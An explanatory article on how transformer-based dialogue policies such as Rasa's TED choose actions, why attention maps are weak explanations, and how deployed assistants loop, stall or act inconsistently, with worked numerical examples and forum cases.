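# Transformers that choose the next action in deployed systems: why they are hard to explain, and why they loop, stall or ignore the conversation

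## How a transformer chooses the next action, and how the choice goes wrong

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a conversation, and combines information from different positions to produce an output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models are now based on it. Some deployed systems use a transformer to choose what to do next. A customer-service assistant may choose its next reply this way, and so may an agent, which is a program that repeatedly gets an action from a language model, carries it out and feeds back the result.

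The policy is the part of the system that chooses the next action based on the dialogue history. An action is one step the system can take: a reply, a call to a tool such as a reservations database, or waiting for the user. The dialogue history is the ordered record of user messages, system actions and stored values, such as the day of a booking. The policy is learned in training, which sets a very large number of numerical weights. The system calculates each choice from those weights, so an operator has no readable rule to consult when it does something odd.

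### From a conversation to an action

Suppose a customer tells a restaurant's assistant that she wants a table for four on Friday. The assistant asks what time, and she answers "Seven, please." The assistant can now take one of four actions: check availability, pass the conversation to a member of staff, ask another question, or turn the request down.

The system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Attention alone ignores word order, so it would process "a table for four at seven" and "a table for seven at four" in much the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a second list of numbers to each vector, based on the token's position.

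The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It divides those scores by a constant and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The resulting shares are the attention weights, and the layer uses them to average the values:

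Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a query.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through this arithmetic with invented numbers for a customer who wants a refund. The same numbers work for the booking, using just the positions "Friday", "seven" and "please". The query at "please" gives scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 against the three keys. The layer divides these scores by √2, because the queries have length 2, and softmax turns the results into attention weights of 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251. The new vector at "please" combines 31% of the value from "Friday", 44% of the value from "seven" and 25% of its own value, so it now carries the time of the booking.

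A transformer does this many times. The original one ran eight attention operations in parallel in each layer, followed them with a small network, and stacked six such layers to process the input and six more to generate the output. The hidden state is the vector the transformer computes for a position at a given layer. In models that generate output from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the hidden state at the final position can reflect the whole history. The policy uses that vector to score its options.

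Suppose the final hidden state is (1.0, 0.5). Each action has its own learned vector, and the one for checking availability is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives that action a score of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation, with a small constant added for one of the actions, gives 1.35 for passing the conversation to staff, 1.0 for asking a further question and −1.0 for turning the request down. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Checking availability gets 12.18 out of 19.13, a probability of 63.7%.

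The simplest way to finish is greedy decoding, which always takes the option with the highest probability. The alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is: the system divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. Hydari and Iqbal's scores give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Check availability | Pass to staff | Ask a further question | Turn the request down |
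|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1 the assistant would turn away this ordinary booking about once in 50 conversations, and at temperature 2 about once in 13. As the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

### Picking from a list and writing text

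The table fits a policy that picks from a fixed list. *Dialogue Transformers* (Vlasov, Mosig and Nichol, 2019) describes one such policy, TED, from the software company Rasa. TED compares the dialogue with every action on its list and picks the most similar. Such a policy can pick the wrong action, but only from those on the list.

A language model writes its action as text, which a separate program parses once the text is finished. The model generates the text one token at a time, using a softmax over a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. It appends each chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one unlikely token early on can change the action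 from a database lookup to a handover to staff.

The text may also fail to match any valid action. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) lists mistakes that small models make when they call tools: they leave out a required value, make a tool's name plural, or write a date the way a person would. If an assistant sends "Friday" to a reservations database that expects a numeric date, it gets an error even if Friday is the day the customer asked for. The surrounding program may then retry, give up or hand the conversation over.

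Both types of policy share the step that matters most for the later cases. Once the system has acted, it normally appends the action to the dialogue history, along with whatever came back. Gumaan writes this as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where C is the context that the policy receives, a is the action, o is the observation that follows and ⊕ means "append". The policy's own output becomes part of its next input. If the assistant takes "seven" for the number of guests and replies that it will look for a table for seven, that reply now sits in the history beside the customer's request for four, and it feeds into every later choice.

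### Four failures in one booking

A history-unrelated action is one that the conversation so far gives no reason for. For example, the customer says "Seven, please" and the assistant cancels a reservation that she never mentioned. Sampling can produce such an action by chance, as the last column of the table shows. Something in the policy's input other than the customer's request can also make one more likely. In a constructed example from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks for news of a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The paper attributes the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings.

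A system loops when it repeats an action or text in a situation that is the same for the purposes of the task. For example, the assistant asks what time, the customer says seven, and the assistant asks what time again. Checking availability twice is not a loop if the customer changed the hour in between. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counts each full repetition after the first occurrence as one retry, so AAAAAA contains five retries and ABABABAB contains three.

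A system can also stall, which means it stops making progress on the task without repeating itself. It may fall silent or keep working without result. For example, the assistant may have the day, time and party size, but choose to wait for the user while the user waits for a reply. Or it may find a free table at seven, then check quarter past seven, half past seven and the following Friday, and never book anything. A monitor that counts identical actions would miss the second kind of stall because each check is different.

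Run-to-run variation means that the same input leads to different actions, either after retraining or between two calls to one model. For example, an assistant might check availability for one customer on Monday, then transfer another to a member of staff on Tuesday after an identical conversation. Training the same design twice can produce policies that behave differently, so Vlasov and colleagues plotted the mean and spread of three runs. Between calls to one model, the obvious source of variation is sampling.

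Greedy decoding should remove that source of variation, but some variation remains in practice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The company traced the difference to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. After engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the calculation was slower. A speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with the standard software. Rounding of this kind can change which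 token is chosen only when the top scores are nearly tied. It would not overturn a score of 2.5 against 1.35, but a long text contains many tokens, and a single near tie can be enough to make two runs differ.

### Why a fixed policy can repeat for ever

After training, a policy with greedy decoding behaves as a fixed function f (leaving rounding aside), so it always chooses the action f(h) for a history h. If that action leaves h unchanged, the policy receives h again and repeats the action at every later step. The loop ends only when the user sends a new message, a tool returns a different result, or the system reaches a cap (a fixed upper limit on steps, calls, time or cost).

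A policy can receive the same input repeatedly even though systems normally append each action to the history. Some policies receive only the last few turns, and after enough repeats those turns are all copies of the same exchange. In other cases, the program around the policy removes entries from the history. Gumaan tested agents that deleted a failed tool call and retried from the clean record, as earlier work had recommended. Task success did not change, but exact repeats rose by a factor of 2.6 because deleting the failure restored the input that had produced it.

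Keeping the failed call in the record can make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan found that the probability of a model writing a given faulty call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the record showed that call failing. When he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, he found that the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The six models he tested were small, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial use. The result does show that changing the input is not enough to change the action unless the change makes a different action more likely.

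Sampling can break an exact repeat, and the table shows that it does so more often at higher temperatures. If the input stays the same, the chance that the assistant checks availability five more times in a row is 0.869⁵, or about 50%, at temperature 0.5, about 10% at temperature 1 and 2% at temperature 2. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, lower temperatures also led to more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons, though the models were diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes low-temperature models that keep returning to the same one or two paths, which it traces to their training. However, a higher temperature also makes the assistant more likely to refuse a normal booking, as the table's last column shows. Nor do fewer repeats guarantee a finished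 task, since one of the diffusion agents repeated itself less than its baseline and completed fewer tasks.

### What an explanation has to provide

Suppose the assistant passed this booking to staff, and the restaurant's manager wants to know why. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drawing on research in the social sciences, says that people ask for explanations in the form "Why P rather than Q?" The manager has left Q unstated. They may want to know why the assistant handed the booking over instead of checking availability, or why it did so instead of refusing, and these questions may have different answers. Either way, a full answer has to cover which parts of the history mattered, how they led to the action through the model's internal steps, and what change would have altered the action.

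Attribution deals with the history: it gives each input or internal component a score for how much it contributed to an output. Qian and colleagues replay the history piece by piece and record how far each new piece raises the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁…Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁…Cᵢ₋₁)

A large jump when "Seven, please" arrives would point to that message. The method then removes single sentences from the highest-scoring pieces and also tests each sentence alone. On eight constructed cases with one model, about 94% of the time the top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked. This shows agreement with people about what looks relevant, but the people may have been wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call for clearly separating the different qualities an explanation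 can have. They single out faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and argue for treating it as a matter of degree.

Which part of the history explains an action depends on the question being asked. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the company's rules and the customer's confirmation explain why it called the cancellation tool, while the reservation number comes from an earlier message. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the task. Its best system found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest commercial model. The paper traces actions to the visible record, not to the model's internal computation.

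The transformer produces attention weights as it runs, but they explain only part of that computation. Each weight is the share of one position's value that a single attention operation mixes in. It doesn't show what that value contains or what later layers do with it.

An explanation can predict a transformer's actions without describing its internal steps. The rule "if day, time and party size are known, check availability" might predict the assistant's action in every test conversation even if the transformer computes that action differently, and the prediction could then be wrong on the first unusual request. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates explanations that only match the model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate activations, layer by layer. Only the second kind describes how the policy chooses an action.

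The remaining part is what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a counterfactual, which is how the output would have differed under some intervention with everything else held fixed. The intervention can be on the input, such as replacing "Seven" with "I don't know yet", or on a component inside the model. Counterfactuals can also expose a bad explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and cites earlier work on methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights. Such methods cannot be explaining anything about the model. If someone tells the manager that the assistant handed over the booking because the customer gave no phone number, the manager can test this by adding a phone number to the conversation and running it again.

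## Rasa's TED policy: how it scores actions and what its attention weights show

Rasa's TED (Transformer Embedding Dialogue) policy dates from 2019 and picks actions from a fixed list. It is far smaller than a modern language model. Its designers published the architecture, the training formula and a map of the attention weights for one conversation. They interpreted the map as showing which earlier turns the policy uses, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can show that.

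### From turns to a score

TED processes a conversation turn by turn rather than word by word. *Unpacking the TED Policy in Rasa Open Source* (White, 2020) lists three parts of the input at each turn: the user's message, the previous system action, and the slots, which are the values the assistant has stored. In the setup that Vlasov and colleagues call modular, a separate program first reduces the message to an intent, such as "inform", and the kinds of detail it contains, such as a time. TED receives these as a row of ones and zeros.

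The slots also become ones and zeros, which record whether a slot has a value, is empty, or doesn't matter to the user, but not the value itself. A booking for Friday and a booking for Saturday therefore give the policy the same input. Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020) explain a similar choice in *Where is the context?* by arguing that a hotel's exact star rating should not affect which action comes next. TED also has an end-to-end setup, where it receives the words of each message without their order and picks a reply from a list of existing replies.

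TED joins the three parts into one vector per turn and passes the sequence of vectors through a transformer, in which each turn can attend to itself and to earlier turns. By default, this transformer has one layer with four attention heads (parallel attention operations), according to *Policies*, Rasa's documentation for version 3. The policy receives the whole conversation since the session began unless a developer limits it to a set number of recent turns.

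A learned layer then converts the transformer's output at the current turn into 20 numbers, called the dialogue embedding. Another converts each action on the list into 20 numbers of its own. The score of an action is the dot product of the two (matching entries multiplied and added):

S = h_dialogueᵀ h_action

The action with the highest score wins. In version 3, softmax turns the scores into confidences.

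Suppose the restaurant's customer requests a table for four on Friday, interrupts her booking to ask "Is there parking?", gets an answer, and then says "Seven, please." To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses invented numbers, one attention head, embeddings of two numbers instead of 20, and no steps between attention and the final score.

| Turn | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "A table for four on Friday" | 0.2 | (4, 0) |
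| "Is there parking?" | 0.6 | (1, 1) |
| "Seven, please" | 0.2 | (3, 0) |

The weighted values add up to a dialogue embedding of (2.0, 0.6). The action vectors are (2, 0) for checking availability, (0, 5) for asking for a missing detail and (0.5, 1) for passing the conversation to staff. Their scores are 4.0, 3.0 and 1.6. Softmax turns these into 68.6%, 25.2% and 6.2%, so the assistant checks availability.

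TED learns its weights from example conversations that give the right action at every step. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one conversation is

L = −⟨S⁺ − log(e^(S⁺) + Σ e^(S⁻))⟩

S⁺ is the score of the right action, and S⁻ is the score of a wrong one. The sum runs over a sample of wrong actions, called negative samples. The angle brackets mean an average over the steps of the conversation. Version 3 draws 20 negative samples by default.

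The expression inside the brackets is the logarithm of the right action's softmax probability, calculated over only that action and the sampled wrong ones. If checking availability was the right action in the example, and the other two actions are the negative samples, the loss at that step is −(4.0 − log 79.6), or 0.38. If asking for a detail had been right, the loss would be 1.38. Training lowers the loss by raising the right action's score relative to the others. The formula has no term for the attention weights, so a pattern of attention that makes no sense to a person can still produce good scores and a low loss.

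### Conversations with digressions

Vlasov and colleagues expected a transformer to suit conversations in which people wander off the subject and come back. They tested this on data from an earlier Rasa project, *Few-Shot Generalization Across Dialogue Tasks* (Vlasov, Drissner-Schmid and Nichol, 2018). The team on that project wrote a first set of conversations by hand, trained a policy on them, let a simulated user talk to it, and then fixed the policy's mistakes by hand. At each turn, the simulated user was equally likely to cooperate, ask why the assistant needed the information, ask whether it could show results yet, correct an earlier answer, or make small talk. This produced 108 different hotel conversations, 78 for training and 30 for testing.

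A test conversation counts as correct only if every action in it is right. The generated conversations average 29.4 actions, so a policy that got 99% of its actions right, with errors spread at random, would complete only about 74% of conversations of that length without a mistake.

The comparison included two policies built on the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads a sequence in order and updates a running memory. One was a plain LSTM, and the other was REDP, the Recurrent Embedding Dialogue Policy from the 2018 project, which adds attention and can copy an earlier action. Over three training runs, TED performed about as well as REDP and much better than the plain LSTM, though REDP did better with very few training conversations. In this data the assistant always repeats its last question after a digression, which suits a policy that can copy.

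The result shows that TED can return to the task after an interruption, but it doesn't show how. A remark about the weather doesn't tell the policy which question to ask next, so it needs another source for that information. It could attend to an earlier turn, or it could use the slots, since the current input already shows which details are missing. In the 2018 experiments, REDP eventually got every test conversation right even after Vlasov and colleagues removed all its attention, though it needed more training data and still had its LSTM memory.

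### High accuracy without the history

MultiWOZ 2.1 contains 10,438 conversations in which one person plays a customer and another plays a clerk who can look up hotels, restaurants, trains and other services in Cambridge. Vlasov and colleagues excluded 1,377 conversations with incomplete labels and used 7,249 for training and 1,812 for testing. They ran each policy with the last ten turns of history, then with only the last two, which are the customer's latest message and the system action before it. The LSTM policy in this comparison is TED with an LSTM in place of its transformer.

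| Policy | Accuracy, 10 turns | Accuracy, 2 turns | F1, 10 turns | F1, 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED, modular | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TED, end-to-end | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| LSTM, modular | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, end-to-end | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Accuracy is the share of predicted actions that match the clerk's. F1 combines how often the policy is right when it predicts an action with how many of that action's real occurrences it finds. Vlasov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to some labels occurring far more often than others. The label for saying goodbye occurs 4,759 times, while one combination of restaurant actions occurs 11 times.

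Dropping eight of the ten turns lowers TED's accuracy by at most 0.04 and its F1 by at most 0.08, and slightly improves the end-to-end LSTM. This is why Vlasov and colleagues call MultiWOZ nearly history-independent. In an example from Mosig and colleagues, the clerk offers two hotels, the customer picks one and asks to book it for five nights, and the clerk then asks for the day and the number of guests. The clerk's question is predictable from the last exchange alone. Mosig and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers who played the customers had no real interest in the answers and wanted to finish quickly.

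The same paper found that the scores are also limited because clerks did different things after identical histories. With several restaurants available, for example, one clerk recommends a favourite and another lists them all. As a result, a program that memorised sequences of up to ten events reached an F1 of only 0.84 on the data it had memorised. Mosig and colleagues added information about availability, merged similar actions and removed ambiguous conversations until this program scored 1.0, which left 1,691 of the 8,534 conversations they could process.

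On this cleaned set, modular TED had a test accuracy of 0.92 with ten turns of history and 0.91 with two, so the high score is weak evidence that the policy follows the conversation. A test can reveal whether a policy uses the history only if the right action depends on it. *What Did You Say?* (2022) found few such cases for a related task, keeping track of what the customer wants. Only 3.5% of test turns in MultiWOZ and 9.6% in another common collection, the Schema-Guided Dialogue data (SGD), required looking beyond the most recent exchange, so a system could fail on all of those turns and still have a high overall score.

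Mosig and colleagues blamed the data for this, not the policy. They argued that TED had already been shown to attend to relevant parts of a much longer history, so their conclusion depends heavily on the attention map.

### What the attention map shows

The map covers one conversation with several small-talk remarks in a row. Each row is a turn at which the policy predicts an action, and each column is a turn it can attend to. When the assistant goes back to asking for booking details, the small-talk turns get almost no weight, and most of it falls on a few other turns. Vlasov and colleagues conclude that the learned weights "are easily interpretable and reflect dialogue logic". They say this holds for any number of small-talk turns, but the map shows only one case.

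Low attention weights are more informative than high ones. In a transformer with one layer, an earlier turn can affect the current prediction only through attention or through something the system has stored, such as a slot. If every head gives a small-talk turn almost no weight, and the turn's value vector is not unusually large, very little information from that turn reaches the prediction through attention. The argument is weaker for a transformer with several layers, because the turns that do get weight may already include information from the small talk, added in a lower layer. The argument also requires checking every head, and a single attention map shows either one head or some combination of them.

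We can infer less from a high weight, because several steps lie between it and the chosen action. The weight multiplies a value vector, which may be large or small and may point in any direction. The transformer combines the result with the output of the other heads, adds back the current turn's own vector, rescales the total and passes it through a small network. TED then converts this into the dialogue embedding and compares it with every action. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which studies how models use parts of an image, says the same later steps can transform and redistribute the signal. It also says attention can still be a useful clue, because the weight controls how much of each source goes into the attention output.

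The booking example shows how an attention map can mislead. The parking question has 60% of the attention, so it would be the brightest cell in its row. Its weighted value is (0.6, 0.6), which adds 1.2 to the score for checking availability and 3.0 to the score for asking for a missing detail. The parking question therefore favored asking for a detail, but the assistant checked availability. Attention weights are never negative, so a reader can't tell from the map whether a turn supports the chosen action or works against it.

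### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and whether different weights lead to different predictions. Both should be true if the weights explain a prediction. They mainly tested LSTMs with an attention step on top, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

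For the first test, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by removal, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.3 for film reviews, and 0.05 and 0.14 for the two classes in a set of newsgroup posts. For the second test, they shuffled the weights or searched for very different ones, and often found weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while another set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction.

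In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand for each review, separately from the model that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and argued that the model's own weights aren't meaningless just because other weights would have worked.

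They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by forcing the model to weight every word equally. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both of their news tasks because a task that doesn't need attention cannot test whether attention explains anything. MultiWOZ has the same weakness as a test of whether a policy uses history.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the simple network scored an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. The researchers then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on some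 tasks, which they said should give pause to anyone looking for one true account of how a model links input to output. But the weights from those models were usually poor guides for the simple network, which scored an F1 of 0.503 with them on the diabetes task.

Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. The existence of other explanations is a serious objection if an explanation has to be faithful to the model's computation, but not if it only has to be plausible to a person. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) took a middle position, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" which inputs matter but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

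These experiments don't transfer directly to TED. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in a simple model that processes each word separately before attention. They suspected that the LSTM weakened the agreement because it mixes the whole text into every position, so a weight on a position doesn't apply to a single word. One-layer TED is closer to the simple model in this respect, since each value comes from a single turn, while a large language model with dozens of layers is closer to the LSTM.

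More recent work on transformers offers evidence for both sides. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on a number theory problem with inputs at numbered positions. It measured each position's causal effect by activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state and records the change in output. Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. Position 11, one of the two most attended, was not in the top ten by effect. Attention correctly picked out prime-numbered positions as important in general, but it did not reliably show which individual positions mattered most.

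In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased working language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% to see whether predictions improved. Two models showed no effect, one got worse in a preliminary test, and one had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. The models were small, with at most 3.2 billion weights. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, but some of the tests that found no effect were at longer distances. The experiment also increased attention to a whole class of words at once, so it provides little evidence about the effect of changing attention to one important turn.

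By contrast, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, a method that learns to combine the attention weights of many heads to predict the effect of removing part of the input. It matched the quality of earlier methods that need far more computation. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also accounts for the size and direction of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. In tests that removed tokens from the computation, this measure identified important tokens better than raw attention did in every model and data set tested.

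Few of these results support reading a single attention map as an explanation, and the positive ones depend on combining or correcting the weights. They also rely on the same standard as Jain and Wallace's first test, that an input matters to the extent that removing it changes the output.

### Removing a turn and scoring again

We can apply that standard to the booking too by deleting one earlier turn, letting softmax redistribute the attention among the remaining turns, and scoring the actions again. The final turn has to stay because its query produces the attention weights. Without the opening request, the parking question gets 75% of the attention and "Seven, please" gets 25%. Without the parking question, the other two turns get 50% each.

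| History | Dialogue embedding | Check availability | Ask for a detail | Pass to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | (2.0, 0.6) | 68.6% | 25.2% | 6.2% |
| Without the opening request | (1.5, 0.75) | 29.9% | 63.4% | 6.7% |
| Without the parking question | (3.5, 0) | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Removing the opening request changes the action, although that turn had only 20% of the attention. Removing the parking question, which had 60%, only raises the assistant's confidence in the action it had already chosen. The opening request, not the parking question, therefore helps explain why the assistant checked availability instead of asking another question.

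With a real TED policy, the tester would also have to clear the slots that the deleted turn had filled. Otherwise the later turns would still record that the day and the party size are known, and the request would seem not to matter. Ordinary text causes the same problem when a conversation repeats itself. *TPBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that shorten conversations, asks a model for the final value of something that changed along the way. It deletes the turn with the change and, as a control, deletes a comparable but irrelevant turn instead:

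| What *TPBench* removes | Accuracy on SGD | Accuracy on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant turn | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| The turn with the change | 0.508 | 0.391 |
| That turn and every other turn containing the answer | 0.070 | 0.019 |

Removing an irrelevant turn left accuracy at the level of the full conversation, so the shorter text alone does not explain the drop in the second row. The much larger drop in the third row shows that the model could often find the answer elsewhere. In 102 of the 128 SGD conversations, one of the assistant's own turns contained the answer. The MultiWOZ figures also show that answering a question can depend heavily on the conversation history, even though the clerk's next action rarely does.

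An assistant's turn can also pass on information from an earlier one. If the assistant says "A table for four on Friday, at what time?", a removal test may identify that sentence as the source and miss the customer's request that it repeats. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains backwards one step at a time, from the output to the turn it depends on and then to whatever that turn depends on. In its tests, this found 82–94% of the true sources, while methods that process the conversation in one pass found 11–38%.

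A deletion can also produce a conversation unlike any the policy saw in training, in which case the new score may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) holds that an explanation is faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses. *LOTAPO* (2026), a method for training models that search for information over several turns, replaces a turn with a placeholder and keeps everything after it. This preserves the structure of the conversation, although the placeholder may also be unfamiliar to the model.

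Controls matter just as much when researchers remove parts of the model instead of parts of the input. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) switched off single attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The heads chosen as important for one task seemed to matter more for that task than for unrelated arithmetic, but randomly chosen heads would have shown a difference that large about 8% of the time, and about 27% in a larger repeat run.

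TED's attention map for small talk would be easy to test by removing turns. Small talk fills no slots, and the training data include conversations without it, so deleting it leaves the kind of input the policy was trained on. If TED ignores small talk when it returns to the booking, its scores for the next question should barely change. A large change would mean that the small talk affected the decision in some way the map does not show.

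## Rasa assistants in use: wrong actions, repeated actions and the built-in limits

In a working Rasa assistant, TED is usually one of several policies that can choose the next action. To explain an action, a developer first has to find out which policy chose it.

### Which policy decides

The rule policy follows rules that the developer wrote, such as answering a greeting with a greeting. The memoization policy stores the training stories, which are the example conversations that TED also learns from. If the recent turns of the conversation match one of those stories, it predicts that story's next action with a confidence of 1.0. Otherwise it makes no prediction. TED gives every action a confidence.

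Rasa chooses the prediction with the highest confidence and uses priority only to break ties. Rules have a priority of 6, memorised stories 3 and TED 1. Rasa's code reference lists two exceptions. Predictions that don't depend on a user message take precedence over all others, and predictions made from the message's raw text take precedence over those made from its intent. If an action has just failed because its own program rejected the request to run, Rasa sets the action's confidence to 0 for the next prediction, which prevents one kind of immediate repeat.

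Suppose the restaurant's stories include a booking in which the customer gives the day, the party size and the time without interruption. If a new customer does the same, Rasa takes the memorised action, which has a confidence of 1.0, and TED's 68.6% for checking availability has no effect. If she asks about parking halfway through and no story covers that, the memoization policy finds no match and Rasa uses TED's prediction. Rasa therefore tends to rely on TED in conversations that the developer didn't write down, where there is the least evidence about what TED will do.

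The assistant's log records which policy won. If it was a rule or a story, the developer can read it and correct it, but if it was TED, the log shows a confidence score and no reason for the choice. An undated blog post, *Rasa*, makes this one of its main objections to the software, arguing that developers can find and fix bugs in ordinary code but can only give a deep learning model more data when it goes wrong.

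### Predictions that change after retraining

Developers have described wrong and inconsistent actions on Rasa's public forum. These anecdotes give no failure rate, because people post when an assistant fails and nobody counts the assistants that work. Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots*, found 5,271 distinct Rasa chatbots on GitHub in January 2025, but they did not count failures, and many of the chatbots did very little. Rasa now directs new users to a later design called CALM.

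In *TED policy predicton not consistent*, Akshay, a developer using Rasa 2.8.12, reported different results on the same stories. Sometimes the assistant worked, sometimes it chose the wrong action, and sometimes it chose the right one with such low confidence that it sent its fallback reply instead. Retraining without changing anything fixed the problem, though he sometimes had to retrain several times.

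The cause isn't clear from his post. He wrote that he retrained the NLU, the separate program that turns a message into an intent. If that program labels a message differently after retraining, TED gets a different input and may choose a different action even if TED hasn't changed.

Retraining TED can also change which actions it chooses, because Rasa doesn't fix the random seed by default. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the sample of wrong actions in the loss. Training also switches off 10% of the dialogue features at random and joins stories at random into as many as 500 longer ones. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, the assistant would reply differently if the right action scored 0.31 after one training run and 0.29 after the next.

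Fixing the seed only makes training repeatable. If one seed produces a policy that hands ordinary bookings to staff, training again with that seed and the same data will normally produce the same mistake. A developer who retrains until the assistant handles the conversations they tried may end up with a model that does worse on other conversations, and would need a separate set of test conversations to find out.

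### Ten actions without waiting for the user

Rasa treats waiting for the user as an action called "listen", which a policy has to predict like any other. In an older version of the code, hosted by Code Climate, the program responds to each user message by getting a prediction and carrying out the action, and it repeats these steps until a policy predicts "listen". After "Seven, please", for example, the assistant might check availability, report a free table and then listen.

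If no policy predicts "listen", the program stops after ten predictions and writes "Circuit breaker tripped" in its log. Developers can attach a function that runs at this point, for example to send an apology. Without one, the user receives only whatever messages the ten actions produced.

The forum thread *Error* includes a log of such a loop from November 2020. The developer had replaced Rasa's standard fallback with a custom one. When a test user wrote "now fallback", no story or rule matched, so the assistant ran the custom fallback with a confidence of 0.20 and sent its message. The input for the next prediction was identical to the previous one. It contained the same intents and the same earlier reply, but not the fallback that had just run. The assistant repeated its prediction about every two and a half seconds until it reached the limit, and the user received ten copies of the message.

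The developer found that the loop disappeared when the custom fallback returned no events (the entries that Rasa adds to the history). In another thread, *Problem with action_default_fallback*, returning no events seems to have caused the loop. That assistant also ran its fallback ten times and then stopped replying. A forum user pointed out that the custom fallback sent a message but returned an empty list, while Rasa's own version returns an instruction to undo the user's last message.

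Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* explains that this instruction returns the conversation to its state before the message, so the message doesn't affect later predictions. Without it, the unfamiliar message stayed in the history, where it probably kept the confidence low and triggered the fallback again. In both threads, the limit ended the loop only after nine unnecessary repeats.

Undoing the message has a drawback too, because it restores the history that led to the fallback. If the user keeps sending the same message, the assistant could ask her to rephrase indefinitely, with no record of having asked before.

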